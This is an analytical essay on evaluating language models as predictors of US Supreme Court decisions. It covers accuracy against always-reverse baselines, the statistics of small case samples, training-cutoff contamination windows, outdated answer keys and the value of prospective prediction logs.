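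*LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (Haim et al., 2026) tested several general-purpose models on OT2023 by prompting them, without extra training. According to Stiglitz, the models got 76–82% of cases right, slightly less than the human crowd's 83% that term. With about 60 cases in the term, the best model was within a case or so of the crowd. The models' scores are above the Court's usual reversal rate of about 66–70%, so they probably did better than always predicting reversal would have, though the margin depends on the rate that term.

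It is much less certain that the models had not seen the rulings. The Court finished OT2023 in early July 2024. Models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 have later cutoffs, so they could have been trained on every decision of the term. Only a model with a cutoff around autumn 2023 would have missed them all. Stiglitz does not name the models that Haim and colleagues used. Unless those models had a cutoff that early, or the predictions were made before the rulings, the study is a backtest on cases the models may have encountered in training.

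Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten models the facts and a yes-or-no legal question from 110 Supreme Court cases, all decided by June 2025 and each with one majority opinion and one dissent. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, both released in July 2026. Their training data probably covered most or all of the cases, so the test shows how high newer models can score when the cases are familiar.

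On average, the models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 57%. Claude Opus 5 reached 97%, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 reached 95%, and Qwen3.7-Flash scored lowest at 77%. Zheng and colleagues attribute these results mostly to recall.

The models scored 76–82% on OT2023, below the 91% figure, which suggests that they did not remember most of the outcomes. But even partly remembering a few cases could have added several points, which is about the size of their probable lead over the always-reverse baseline.

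Zheng and colleagues also found that the remembered outcome was hard to override. They gave the models a profile of an unnamed Justice's legal philosophy, based on earlier opinions, and asked them to predict that Justice's answer. The models were right for 83% of the Justices who had written the majority opinion but only 41% of those who had written the dissent. The profiles helped, since without them the models matched the dissent only 9% of the time. But even with a profile, the models gave the Court's answer more often than the dissenter's.

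These results cannot show how well the July 2026 models predict unseen rulings. Under the strict rule that a ruling must come after a model's release, those models can be tested only on rulings from OT2026, most of which the Court will issue in 2027.

### Too many party-line votes

In two tests on more recent terms, language models predicted ideological splits among the Justices much more often than they occurred.

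Sarah Isgur, the editor of SCOTUSblog, gave a popular AI model the briefs from every case in the Supreme Court's October 2024 term. She reports in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* that the model predicted unanimous rulings in 21% of cases and 6–3 rulings in 42%. The actual shares were 42% and 15%. In a term of 56 decisions, the model therefore predicted unanimous rulings in about 12 cases, when there were about 24, and 6–3 splits in about 24 cases, when there were about eight.

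Isgur concludes that language models are "notoriously bad" at predicting the Court's decisions. Her figures support only a narrower claim, about predicting the size of the majority. A model that predicts a 6–3 reversal still has the right winner if the Court reverses 9–0. She does not say how often the model picked the right winner, so its score can't be compared with the always-reverse baseline. She also does not name the model or say when it was tested, so it is unclear whether the test was prospective. Even if the model had already been trained on the rulings, it got the vote counts badly wrong.

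*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026), the most thorough study of language models on a recent term, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of OT2025. All four models came out before the term opened on October 6, 2025, so their original training data cannot have included its rulings. The models could still have found the rulings through web search if the researchers left it on and asked after the decisions. The abstract does not give the dates of the predictions, and the article is dated July 10, 2026, after the term had ended.

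Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual scores overstated their ability. Much of the models' accuracy on votes came from the Justices' usual ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case.

Two rulings from that term show how this can happen. A rule that always puts the six conservative Justices on one side and the three liberals on the other would have predicted a 6–3 win for President Trump in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case. He lost 6–3 because Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted with the liberals. The rule would have got six of the nine votes and the 6–3 count right, but the winner wrong. In *Chatrie*, the geofence case, it would have predicted a 6–3 win for the government. Chatrie won 6–3, so the rule would again have got six votes and the count right but the winner wrong.

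Such a rule can score well over a whole term. Suppose a quarter of the cases split exactly along ideological lines and the rule gets six of nine votes right in each of the others. It would then score 75% on votes, one point more than Stiglitz's fine-tuned model did in OT2024, using no fact about the legal dispute except which side conservatives would be expected to favor. A tester who reports accuracy on votes should therefore also report the score of a rule like this one, for the same reason that case scores need the always-reverse baseline.

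The models in Stillwell and Harrington's study predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds. Justices who disagree about gun rights, for example, may all agree that the person challenging a gun law had no right to sue. A model that predicts a party-line vote in such a case has missed the legal question that decided it. This error matters for a constitutional test because it suggests that the model is predicting from the politics of the dispute.

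The models predicted more splits than occurred, even though the term had many. Law360's *Breaking Down The Vote* describes stark ideological divisions in October Term 2025, particularly in the last days of June.

The abstract of *Predicting the Court* does not include how many winners the models picked or how they compared with the always-reverse baseline. The 73% baseline from OT2024 may also be too high for this term because, according to Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, the Justices found fault with the federal appeals courts less often in OT2025 than in several earlier terms. If the reversal rate fell, a model with 75% accuracy would have beaten the baseline by more than it would have in OT2024.

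### Why models might expect so many splits

Isgur blames the press. She cites a study finding that use of words such as "liberal," "conservative," "Democrat" and "Republican" in coverage of the Court tripled between 1980 and 2023. A model trained on that coverage would learn to expect party-line votes. This explanation is plausible, but her trial does not test it.

The way testers ask for votes may also contribute. Suppose a model gives each conservative Justice a 55% chance of voting to reverse and each liberal a 45% chance. These are close to coin flips, but if the model must give the more likely vote for each Justice, it will predict a 6–3 reversal along ideological lines. The Justices' actual votes tend to move together, since a strong argument can persuade both liberals and conservatives, and many cases end 9–0. Testers could check for this problem by asking the model for the probability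 of a unanimous ruling.

Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that models can use more than political labels. Their profile of a Justice has fourteen scales, such as whether the Justice follows a law's text or its purpose. One scale is openly political, ranging from limited government and traditional values to active government and progressive change. In the version of the test that gave more weight to recent opinions, the full profile raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the profile without the political scale raised it by about 10.

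The other thirteen scales still involve politics. One asks whether the law should treat everyone the same or correct structural disadvantages, which also divides liberals from conservatives. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate. The models' training data probably covered these cases, so the test does not show how they would use a profile on a new one.

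Models do not always predict a party-line split. The three commercial products that predicted *Chatrie* before the ruling all put Roberts and Gorsuch on the same side as the liberals. Those products had the argument transcript, while Isgur gave her model only the briefs. The Justices' questions may have helped the products avoid an ideological guess, but one case is not enough to tell.

### SCOTUSbot

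The Economist has used a forecasting tool called SCOTUSbot since the summer of 2025. Its article *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) explains that the tool creates a "digital twin" of each Justice from that Justice's votes, speeches and writings, then uses the nine twins to predict a case. The article was published on May 28 and gave the tool's predictions for three cases on which the Court had not yet ruled.

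In *Trump v. Barbara*, the birthright citizenship case, SCOTUSbot predicted that the administration would lose 8–1. In *Trump v. Cook*, about the president's attempt to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, it predicted a 7–2 or 6–3 loss. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, it predicted that the Court would entrench a stronger view of presidential power.

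Trump's side had asked the Court to act in all three cases, so a rule that always picks the side that asked would have him winning each time. The prediction for *Slaughter* matches that rule, so a correct answer there would add little to SCOTUSbot's record. The other two predictions go against the rule and are better tests.

The administration lost *Barbara*, as SCOTUSbot had predicted and the simple rule had not. Feldman notes that Justices from both ideological blocs ruled against the administration, which SCOTUSbot's 8–1 forecast had implied. But press reports had also predicted the loss, so the result does not show that SCOTUSbot forecasts better than ordinary commentary.

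The Economist describes two earlier versions of the tool as "reasonably accurate" on important rulings but doesn't give a count of right and wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether SCOTUSbot beats the always-reverse baseline overall. The choice of cases makes this harder to judge, because famous disputes attract the most commentary and may be easier to predict than the rest of the docket. A forecast such as "7–2 or 6–3" also needs a scoring rule, since counting either result as correct gives the tool two chances to get the vote right.

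A contest with human forecasters could provide a better record. Before OT2025 began, Good Judgment Open set up the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* with The Economist and invited people to try to beat the language models at predicting several of the term's prominent cases. The two sides' Brier scores are directly comparable if both give probabilities for the same cases on the same dates, but the humans have an unfair advantage if they can update their forecasts after the model's last one.

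Justice Sotomayor told an audience at the University of Alabama that the success of such tools "shows we're way too predictable," according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. The article cites the random forest's 70.2% accuracy on cases since 1816 as support, but predicting the more common outcome of the previous ten years would have scored 67.5%. The human crowd's 81% accuracy on votes in OT2024 is better support for her concern, since always predicting a vote to reverse scored only 65%.

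## How few constitutional rulings there are each year

Stiglitz's fine-tuned model predicted 82% of cases correctly in October Term 2024, compared with 73% for always guessing reversal, a lead of five cases out of 56. A lead that small could easily be luck because one term has so few decisions, and most of them are not about the Constitution.

### Counting the supply

The U.S. Supreme Court decided more than 160 cases a year in the 1980s. Chemerinsky's *By the numbers* reports 56 signed decisions in OT2024 and between 52 and 59 in each of the five terms before that. The Court's *Opinions of the Court* list shows 56 again in OT2025. Other counts of OT2025 differ slightly because they follow different rules. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* counts 57 argued cases with a written opinion, and Bomboy's *The Supreme Court in Review* (2026) counts 59 cases heard.

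*The Statistics* (2025), an annual set of tables in the Harvard Law Review, sorts decisions by their principal legal issue and counts only 13 constitutional decisions among 58 in OT2024. (The total is higher than Stiglitz's because it includes two more unsigned opinions with substantial reasoning.) Counting by the issue areas in the Supreme Court Database, a research dataset that classifies every decision, could overstate the number, because those areas describe what a dispute was about rather than which law decided it. Four of the areas that Stiglitz reports for the same term sound constitutional, and together they contain 25 cases: criminal procedure (10), civil rights (8), the First Amendment (4) and due process (3). In *The Statistics*, the principal issue in all five federal criminal cases was sentencing or the meaning of a statute.

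Thirteen decisions are too few to cover the Constitution evenly. Chemerinsky points out that the October 2024 term had no ruling on the scope of police searches, the privilege against self-incrimination or the right to confront witnesses. A test built from that term would not have measured how a model handles any of these subjects.

The Supreme Court Database's *Modern Database* (2025) includes a file with a separate row for each legal provision in a case, which makes constitutional provisions easy to pick out. That release stops at OT2024, however. Sorting the 56 signed decisions of OT2025 by hand, according to the main question in dispute, gives about 17 constitutional cases:

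| Subject | OT2025 decisions |
|---|---|
| Searches | *Case v. Montana*, *Chatrie v. United States* |
| Speech and campaign finance | *Chiles v. Salazar*, *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC* |
| Guns | *United States v. Hemani*, *Wolford v. Lopez* |
| Equal protection and citizenship | *Louisiana v. Callais*, *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, *Trump v. Barbara* |
| Right to counsel, retroactive punishment | *Villarreal v. Texas*, *Ellingburg v. United States* |
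| Property and jury trial | *Pung v. Isabella County*, *FCC v. AT&T* |
| Presidential power | *Trump v. Slaughter* |
| Who can sue, and whom | *Bost v. Illinois*, *First Choice v. Davenport*, *Galette v. New Jersey Transit* |

Another tester could reasonably get a different number. The three cases in the last row concern the power of federal courts and the immunity of states, so a tester interested in individual rights would drop them. All three equal protection and citizenship cases also involved a statute. A tester who counts disputes that mix statutory and constitutional arguments could add *Trump v. Cook*, about removing a governor of the Federal Reserve. According to Dorsey & Whitney (2026), *Watson v. Republican National Committee* was about whether federal election-day statutes override Mississippi's deadline for late-arriving ballots, which is a statutory question even though the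 case sounds constitutional.

### What 46 right out of 56 can show

There is no doubt that Stiglitz's model beat the baseline in OT2024. The uncertainty is about how it would do on other cases of the same kind, which is what a tester wants to know. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that long-run accuracy, by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For small samples, the Wilson formula is a good choice:

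(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 46 of 56 correct, p is 0.821. The first two terms add up to 0.856, the part after the ± sign is 0.106, and the divisor is 1.069. The interval therefore runs from 0.750/1.069 to 0.962/1.069, or 70% to 90%, which includes the baseline's 73%.

With constitutional cases alone, the interval is much wider. A model that got 14 of 17 right would also score 82%, but its interval would run from 59% to 94%. If the baseline's long-run accuracy were 73%, a model would have to get all 17 right to beat it at the usual 5% significance level, since 16 would fall just short.

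A tester can also work out in advance how many cases a comparison needs. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To distinguish a true accuracy p₁ from a fixed benchmark p₀, the number of cases is approximately

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For accuracies of 73% and 82%, the two parts of the numerator are 0.870 and 0.323. Their sum divided by 0.09 is 13.3, and squaring that gives about 176 cases. That is slightly more than three terms at 56 decisions a term, or more than ten years at 17 constitutional decisions a term. A test on a single term of 56 cases would have only about a 30% chance of showing that a model with a true accuracy of 82% was better than 73%.

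### Comparing two models on the same cases

The calculation is different when the tester wants to know which of two models is better. If each model answers its own set of cases, one of them may simply get easier ones. Giving both models the same cases removes that source of noise. Cases that both get right or both get wrong then say nothing about which is better, so the comparison depends on the cases where only one is right. If those make up a share d of the total, and the models' accuracies differ by Δ, the number needed is

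n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²)]² / Δ²

Suppose that one model is right in 82% of cases and the other in 73%, and that exactly one is right in 15% of cases (the better model in 12% and the other in 3%). The formula gives about 143 cases.

| Comparison (82% against 73%) | Rulings needed | Terms, all signed decisions | Terms, 17 constitutional decisions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against a fixed 73% | 176 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
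| Two models, different cases | 674 (337 each) | 12.0 | 39.6 |
| Two models, same cases | 143 | 2.6 | 8.4 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of cases needed, but only if the models usually agree. Comparing two models that often disagree, and are each right about equally often when they do, would take many more cases.

A paired test can also compare a model with the always-reverse baseline. Stiglitz's model got seven affirmances right that the baseline got wrong, and it missed two reversals that the baseline got right. If neither were better, each of those nine cases would be like a coin toss, and a split of 7–2 or more in either direction would happen about 18% of the time. So the paired test does not establish that the model was better either.

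### Why 495 votes are not 495 observations

Scoring by vote would yield more test items, 495 from the 56 signed decisions of OT2025, but they would not be independent, because the nine Justices hear the same arguments about the same dispute and their votes tend to be correlated. The share of unanimous rulings was 42% in OT2024 and just under 44% in OT2025, according to the broadcaster KION. *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term* (Epstein, Martin and Nelson, 2025) shows that even in the divided cases of OT2024, Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas were on the same side 97% of the time, and Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson 90%.

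A model's mistakes also cluster by case. When a model predicts a unanimous reversal and the Court affirms 9–0, its nine wrong vote predictions all come from one mistake about the case. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted the outcome of only one of the six unanimous affirmances in OT2024.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of votes per case and ρ is the correlation between two predictions in the same case. If a correct prediction for one Justice says nothing about the others, ρ is 0. If the predictions for a case are always all right or all wrong, ρ is 1. Dividing the number of votes by D gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information.

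For the always-reverse baseline, ρ can be estimated from public figures, because the baseline is right exactly when a Justice votes to reverse. The vote splits that Epstein and colleagues report imply that two Justices picked at random voted the same way about 74% of the time. About 65% of votes were to reverse, so independent votes would have matched 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of the time. The correlation is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

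ρ = (0.74 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.43

With 495 votes in 56 cases, m is 8.84 and D is about 4.4, so the votes provide as much information as about 113 independent votes. That is about twice the number of cases, so the individual votes do add information.

A model that makes different mistakes for different Justices would have a lower ρ. At a ρ of 0.2, the same votes would be equivalent to about 193 independent votes. Stiglitz's model got 74% of 501 votes right. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if the votes were independent, and about 8 if the model's mistakes clustered as strongly as the baseline's. A tester with the full results can avoid guessing ρ by drawing random samples of whole cases and seeing how much the score varies.

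### More questions per ruling, and more terms

Asking several questions about each ruling has the same drawback. Splitting each of 17 rulings into three questions, as a tester might with *Chatrie*, would produce 51 answers. If the correlation between answers about the same ruling were 0.5, D would be 2, and the 51 answers would provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. The extra questions would still help testers see which part of a case a model got wrong.

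Pooling terms adds new disputes, but the model must not have seen any of them. OT2023, OT2024 and OT2025 together had 171 signed decisions, slightly fewer than the 176 needed to tell 82% from 73%. To have seen none of these rulings, a model would need a training cutoff around autumn 2023, and models with later cutoffs can't be tested on the older ones. Testing each year's leading model on that year's rulings would avoid this problem, but the combined score would cover several models and could not show whether any particular one beats the baseline.

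### Emergency orders

The Court also rules on emergency applications, usually requests to pause a lower court's order or a government policy while a lawsuit continues. In *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, Vladeck (2026) counts 140 of these rulings by the full Court in OT2024 and 133 in OT2025. Both terms had more of these rulings than argued decisions.

Most of these applications make poor test items. *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Davis, 2026) counts 136 applications, of which 49 asked the Court to stop an execution and 32 had already been denied by a single Justice. The Court denied all 81 of these. In October Term 2025, it granted 21 of the 133 applications in Vladeck's count, so a rule that always predicts no relief would have been right about 84% of the time.

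The other 55 applications in Davis's count are more promising, because the Court granted relief in about half of those it ruled on. But a simple rule does well here too, since predicting that the Trump administration always wins would have been right for 19 of its 21 applications with a clear outcome (90%).

These applications also give a tester less to grade answers against than argued cases do. Written opinions accompanied only 31% of the 55, and the Justices do not have to disclose their votes. ProPublica's *A Troubling Milestone* (2026) criticizes the Court for deciding so much by secret ballot, which leaves a tester without a holding or a vote count. Even an order with an opinion may depend on who would suffer more harm while the case continues, so it does not always settle what the Constitution means.

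The main advantage of emergency rulings is their speed. The median time from application to ruling was 22 days, so commentary has less time to build up, although the lower-court litigation is older. Emergency rulings also continue through the summer. The Court issued five unsigned opinions on emergency applications between August 24 and September 25, 2026, when it had no argued cases left to decide. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, those were almost the only new Supreme Court opinions until the next term.

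### Other American courts

The federal appeals courts issue thousands of opinions a year. Unlike the Supreme Court, they have to hear most appeals that losing parties bring, and they usually affirm, so a model should be compared with a baseline that always predicts "affirm." Conflicting rulings are a bigger difficulty. A tester who used both the Fourth Circuit panel's decision in *Chatrie* and the Fifth Circuit's on geofence warrants would have to ask what each court held, because no single answer about the Fourth Amendment would be correct for both. A later Supreme Court ruling can also make an answer wrong, as the Court's decision in *Chatrie* did to the panel's.

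State supreme courts have the final say on their states' constitutions, and State Court Report's *State Case Database* collects their significant decisions on them. It also includes pending cases, so a tester could record a model's predictions before the court rules. The editors choose the cases, so a score on them would not represent state courts' ordinary work. The same question can have opposite answers in different states. South Carolina's supreme court held that courts cannot review claims of partisan gerrymandering under the state's constitution, whereas Pennsylvania's had struck down a congressional map for partisan gerrymandering under its state's constitution in 2018. A model therefore has to apply the right state's constitution, and a tester cannot treat fifty courts' rulings as one body of law.

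Jenkins (2025), in *Can AI forecast California Supreme Court rulings?*, gave ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 the argument transcripts from that court's last 25 cases and asked for the outcome and the vote. A sample that small gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy, as a set of US Supreme Court cases does. If a model got 20 of 25 right, the Wilson interval would run from 61% to 91%. Combining cases from several states would narrow the interval, but the tester would need to report a baseline for each court because courts reverse at different rates.

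### Constitutional courts abroad

Some foreign courts have much larger dockets. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court receives around 5,000 constitutional complaints a year, mostly from individuals who say the state has violated their rights. It upholds about 2%, so a rule that always predicts failure would be right about 98% of the time. The court rejects many complaints without giving reasons, so far fewer decisions have a usable holding.

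Colombia's Constitutional Court issues several hundred rulings a year. Many concern the *tutela*, a fast procedure in which anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right, such as access to medical treatment. Tutela cases are closer to everyday disputes than most US Supreme Court cases are. India's Supreme Court disposes of tens of thousands of cases a year, but most are not constitutional. The Indian constitution requires at least five judges to hear a substantial question about its meaning, and benches that large decide few cases.

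Foreign rulings can show how well a model applies constitutional rules in general, but they are weak evidence of how well it applies American law. A model might fail a Colombian case because it was trained on less Colombian law or because the translation is poor. Success on German constitutional complaints would not show that it can apply the Second Amendment, which has no German equivalent. Each court also needs its own baseline, such as always answering "violation" for the European Court of Human Rights.

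### The hard cases are the ones that reach the top

A larger sample would reduce the noise, but the cases would still be unusual. According to *The Statistics*, the Supreme Court considered 4,021 petitions in OT2024 and granted 68 (1.7%). It granted 4.7% of petitions from people who paid the filing fee and 0.2% of those from people who could not afford it, many of them prisoners. Empirical SCOTUS (2025) warns that argued cases are not fully representative even of the Court's own decisions, since most of its work is choosing which appeals to decline to hear.

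Much of the selection happens before anyone files a petition. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that when both sides can see who will win, they usually settle to save the cost of a trial, so the cases that remain tend to be close. Stiglitz tested this idea with his model's forecasts for OT2024. Most of the predicted chances of reversal were a little above 50%, and few petitioners looked certain to lose. He considers this broadly consistent with the theory after accounting for the Court's own choice of cases.

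Justices can agree on an answer that was hard to see beforehand, so the high share of unanimous rulings doesn't necessarily mean that many of the cases were easy. FantasySCOTUS players got 87% of the 9–0 cases right in OT2024, compared with 75% of the 5–4 cases, so some of the unanimous rulings surprised them too.

Everyday constitutional questions are usually much easier than the ones the Supreme Court decides. If a mayor asks an AI model to draft an ordinance that fines residents for criticizing the city council, the model should recognize the First Amendment problem at once. Such a case is unlikely to reach the Supreme Court, because the city would lose in the lower courts and the Justices would have no reason to take it. A model that scores 75% on Supreme Court rulings could be right about nearly all such ordinances. It could also miss some, for instance because the request describes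 the fine as a measure against disorderly meetings. Testing a model on the Court's rulings does not measure how often it handles ordinary requests correctly, so a tester who wants to estimate that needs a separate set of such requests.

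## How soon a ruling stops being usable

Constitutional rulings are scarce, and they soon stop being usable as held-out test items. The Court decided *Chatrie*, the geofence case, on June 29, 2026. Sixty-four days later, Anthropic released its newest model, Claude Fable 5.1. The model's training data run into June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, so they may include the ruling.

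### The usable window

A ruling can serve as an unseen item for a given model if

c + s < r ≤ t

where r is the date of the ruling, c is the model's training cutoff, s is a safety margin and t is the date of the test. Waiting moves t forward and adds rulings. Switching to a newer model usually moves c forward and removes them.

For backtests, Ma and colleagues also require a question's as-of date to be no earlier than the model's training cutoff. Claude Fable 5, whose cutoff is January 2026, is eligible for a *Chatrie* item dated just after the April 2026 hearing but not for one dated to the July 2025 petition, because its training data cover about half a year of later information that the model is not supposed to have. Ma and colleagues log such questions as excluded instead of marking them wrong, so a recent cutoff does not lower a model's score.

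The safety margin has to cover text that enters a model after its advertised knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, dates the latest training data to August 6, 98 days later. OpenAI's own web crawling ended around May, but the training data also includes ChatGPT users' conversations, subject to their privacy settings. A lawyer who pasted the *Chatrie* opinion into ChatGPT in July could therefore have added it to the training data.

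A tester who trusted the April date would have accepted *Chatrie* as unseen. A three-month margin would have excluded it, but the margin would still have ended a week before the training data did. By Anthropic's dates, Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge through February 2025 and training data through July 2025, a gap of five months. If a developer publishes the date of its latest training data, the tester should count from that date and can keep the margin short.

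The number of rulings that a margin after the cutoff excludes depends on the Court's calendar. After a June cutoff, a three-month margin excludes almost none because of the summer recess. After a January cutoff, the same margin excludes every ruling from February to April, including the tariff ruling of February 20.

### What is left for current models

Applied to October Term 2025 without a safety margin, the formula gives these windows:

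| Model | End of training data | OT2025 signed decisions left, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (stated cutoff) | Those from April onward |
| GPT-6 Astra, by its stated cutoff | April 30, 2026 | Those from May onward |
| GPT-6 Astra, by its latest data | August 6, 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | June 2026 | Few or none |

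The Court had issued seven signed decisions by the end of January, and none of them can serve as held-out test items for Claude Fable 5. Three of the seven (*Bost v. Illinois*, *Case v. Montana* and *Ellingburg v. United States*) were among the term's roughly 17 constitutional cases, so about 14 remain usable.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. A tester cannot use that earlier date to add more rulings to the test, because the card does not list the domains and the model's knowledge may cover the 2025 cases well. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers later releases in the same line, so a tester should not assume an earlier date for GPT-6.2 Astra.

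OT2026 opened on October 5, 2026, and its rulings are new to every model in the table. But the Court has usually issued at most a few signed decisions by early December. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives its release date as November 9. There were therefore practically no rulings in argued cases to test it on when it was released.

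The problem is worse because the Court has entered June in recent terms with about half of its argued cases undecided. If it issues 28 of 56 decisions that month, moving a model's cutoff from the end of May to the end of June reduces the number of usable decisions from that term from 28 to zero, and few new ones are issued until the next year. If the Court issues decisions in OT2026 at the same pace as in OT2025, testers will have about seven signed decisions for Claude Fable 5.2 at the end of January 2027, and the full set only in July. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so by then 5.2 will probably no longer be the version people want to know about.

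A test window that contains only the end of a term also has an unusual mix of cases. Stiglitz's fine-tuned model did better on the divisive June rulings than on the October 2024 term as a whole, so a model tested only on June rulings might look better than it is.

A ruling can also stop being usable because the developer withdraws the model. Anthropic has announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model in the table that could be tested on all 56 decisions. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5 available only until June 9, 2027, a few weeks before the Court normally finishes its term. The date for Claude Fable 5.2 is November 9, 2027, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Distinguishing 82% accuracy from a 73% baseline takes about 176 rulings, and there will not be that many after a June 2026 cutoff until early 2030. A tester who wants a sample of that size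 has to use an open model and keep a copy of it.

### Comparing one generation with the next

Models with different cutoffs usually face different cases, so a higher score may only mean an easier term. A test on news questions shows how misleading the raw scores can be. After Chi and colleagues dropped the questions that had opened before each model's cutoff, GPT-5.4 had 55 left and got 52.7% right. GPT-4o, with an October 2023 cutoff, kept 118 and got 53.4%. (The figure of 118 follows from the published percentages.)

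GPT-5.4 did not have to answer more than half of GPT-4o's questions, so these scores cannot rank the two models or show that almost two years of newer training data and development achieved nothing. Scoring both models on the 55 questions they share would be fairer. For court cases, this means comparing models only on rulings issued after the newer model's cutoff.

Supreme Court terms also seem to differ in difficulty. The FantasySCOTUS crowd got 83% of cases right in the 2023 term and 76% in the 2024 term. The players probably did not get much worse in a year, but with fewer than 60 cases a term, the drop could be chance.

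Human scores on the same cases can help compare models tested on different terms. The best language model in the study of OT2023 and Stiglitz's model in OT2024 both got 82% right, but the first was one point behind the crowd and the second was six points ahead, which suggests an improvement of seven points.

That estimate is very uncertain. If the model and the crowd pick different winners in a fifth of 56 cases, the margin of error is about 12 points for each term's gap and 17 points for the change between terms. The models tested on OT2023 may also have seen some of the rulings in training. And the crowd is a consistent baseline only if its accuracy stays the same, which is doubtful if players come and go or start asking AI models for advice.

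Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) included a human comparison in *FORECASTBENCH*, a general forecasting test. They sampled 200 of their 1,000 questions for humans and set the same due date for humans and models. They prepared each set ten days ahead to leave time for the human survey, but gave the teams running models only 24 hours with the questions. The human set leaves out the more complicated questions because expert forecasters are expensive. A court test would require paying experts again every term and asking them before the rulings come out.

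Testing the old and new models on the same later rulings avoids relying on a crowd. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 can both be tested on the rulings of OT2026. However, Claude Fable 5's training data does not include *Chatrie* or the other decisions of spring 2026, so it would do worse wherever they matter. Putting the relevant new precedents in both prompts removes much of that disadvantage, so the comparison depends more on how well each model uses them.

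If the developer has already withdrawn the old model, a third model can serve as a bridge between it and the new one. Call the models A, B and C, from oldest to newest. The tester measures B's lead over A on one term and C's lead over B on the next, then adds the two leads. Suppose each lead is nine points and exactly one model in each pair is right in 15% of the cases. With 56 cases per term, each lead has a margin of error of about 10 points, and their sum has a margin of about 14 points. Each additional bridge makes the total less certain.

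### When the law changes

An answer key can also go out of date when a later decision changes the law. A test written in 2021 might have asked whether a state may ban most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. The correct answer was no under *Roe v. Wade* and the decisions that followed it, until *Dobbs* changed it to yes in June 2022. A tester who kept using the old key after that would have marked correct answers wrong.

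A decision that narrows or clarifies an earlier one can make an answer key wrong without overruling the earlier case. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Court held that a gun law must fit the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation. Some lower courts demanded a close match among old laws. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court upheld a ban on guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders and explained that a modern law does not need a "historical twin." A key that required a close historical match would now be wrong, but a search for overruled cases would not flag *Bruen*, which is still good law.

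Whether an answer key goes out of date depends on the question. A key for predicting the disposition in *Chatrie* stays correct, because no later ruling can change the fact that the Supreme Court vacated the Fourth Circuit's judgment. The answer to a question about what the Fourth Amendment requires today can change. Part of the answer to the *Chatrie* item probably will, because the Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. "The Court does not decide this" will still correctly describe the June 2026 ruling, but it may soon be an incomplete answer for a Virginia police department asking about the law.

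Testers can date each answer key and have a lawyer recheck the keys after every term. The Supreme Court Database can help because it records when a decision formally alters a precedent. But it won't catch most decisions that narrow a precedent, and it comes out after the term ends.

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) separates outdated answers from other mistakes by using questions about facts that have changed and including the old answer as an option. For a question about which team Lionel Messi plays for, the options are Inter Miami, his former team Paris Saint-Germain, an unrelated answer and "Unknown." A legal version could ask whether the police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location records from Google, and include both the Fourth Circuit panel's answer and the Supreme Court's as options.

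The old answer is harder to interpret in law than in football, where a model that picks Paris Saint-Germain is out of date. A model that picks the panel's answer may be out of date, or it may have reasoned from the precedents to the same conclusion as two dissenting Justices.

### Recording the answer before the ruling

A prospective test does not depend on the model's training cutoff, because the model answers before the ruling exists. Stiglitz's public log for October Term 2025 and National Law Review's test on *Chatrie* are examples. Such a record stays usable even if later models train on the ruling, since that does not change what the earlier model predicted.

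A record of predictions is convincing only if the tester fixes the list of cases, model version, prompt, answer key and scoring rule beforehand and publishes every prediction. Otherwise, someone who tries ten prompts and shows only the best set of answers can look skilled by luck alone.

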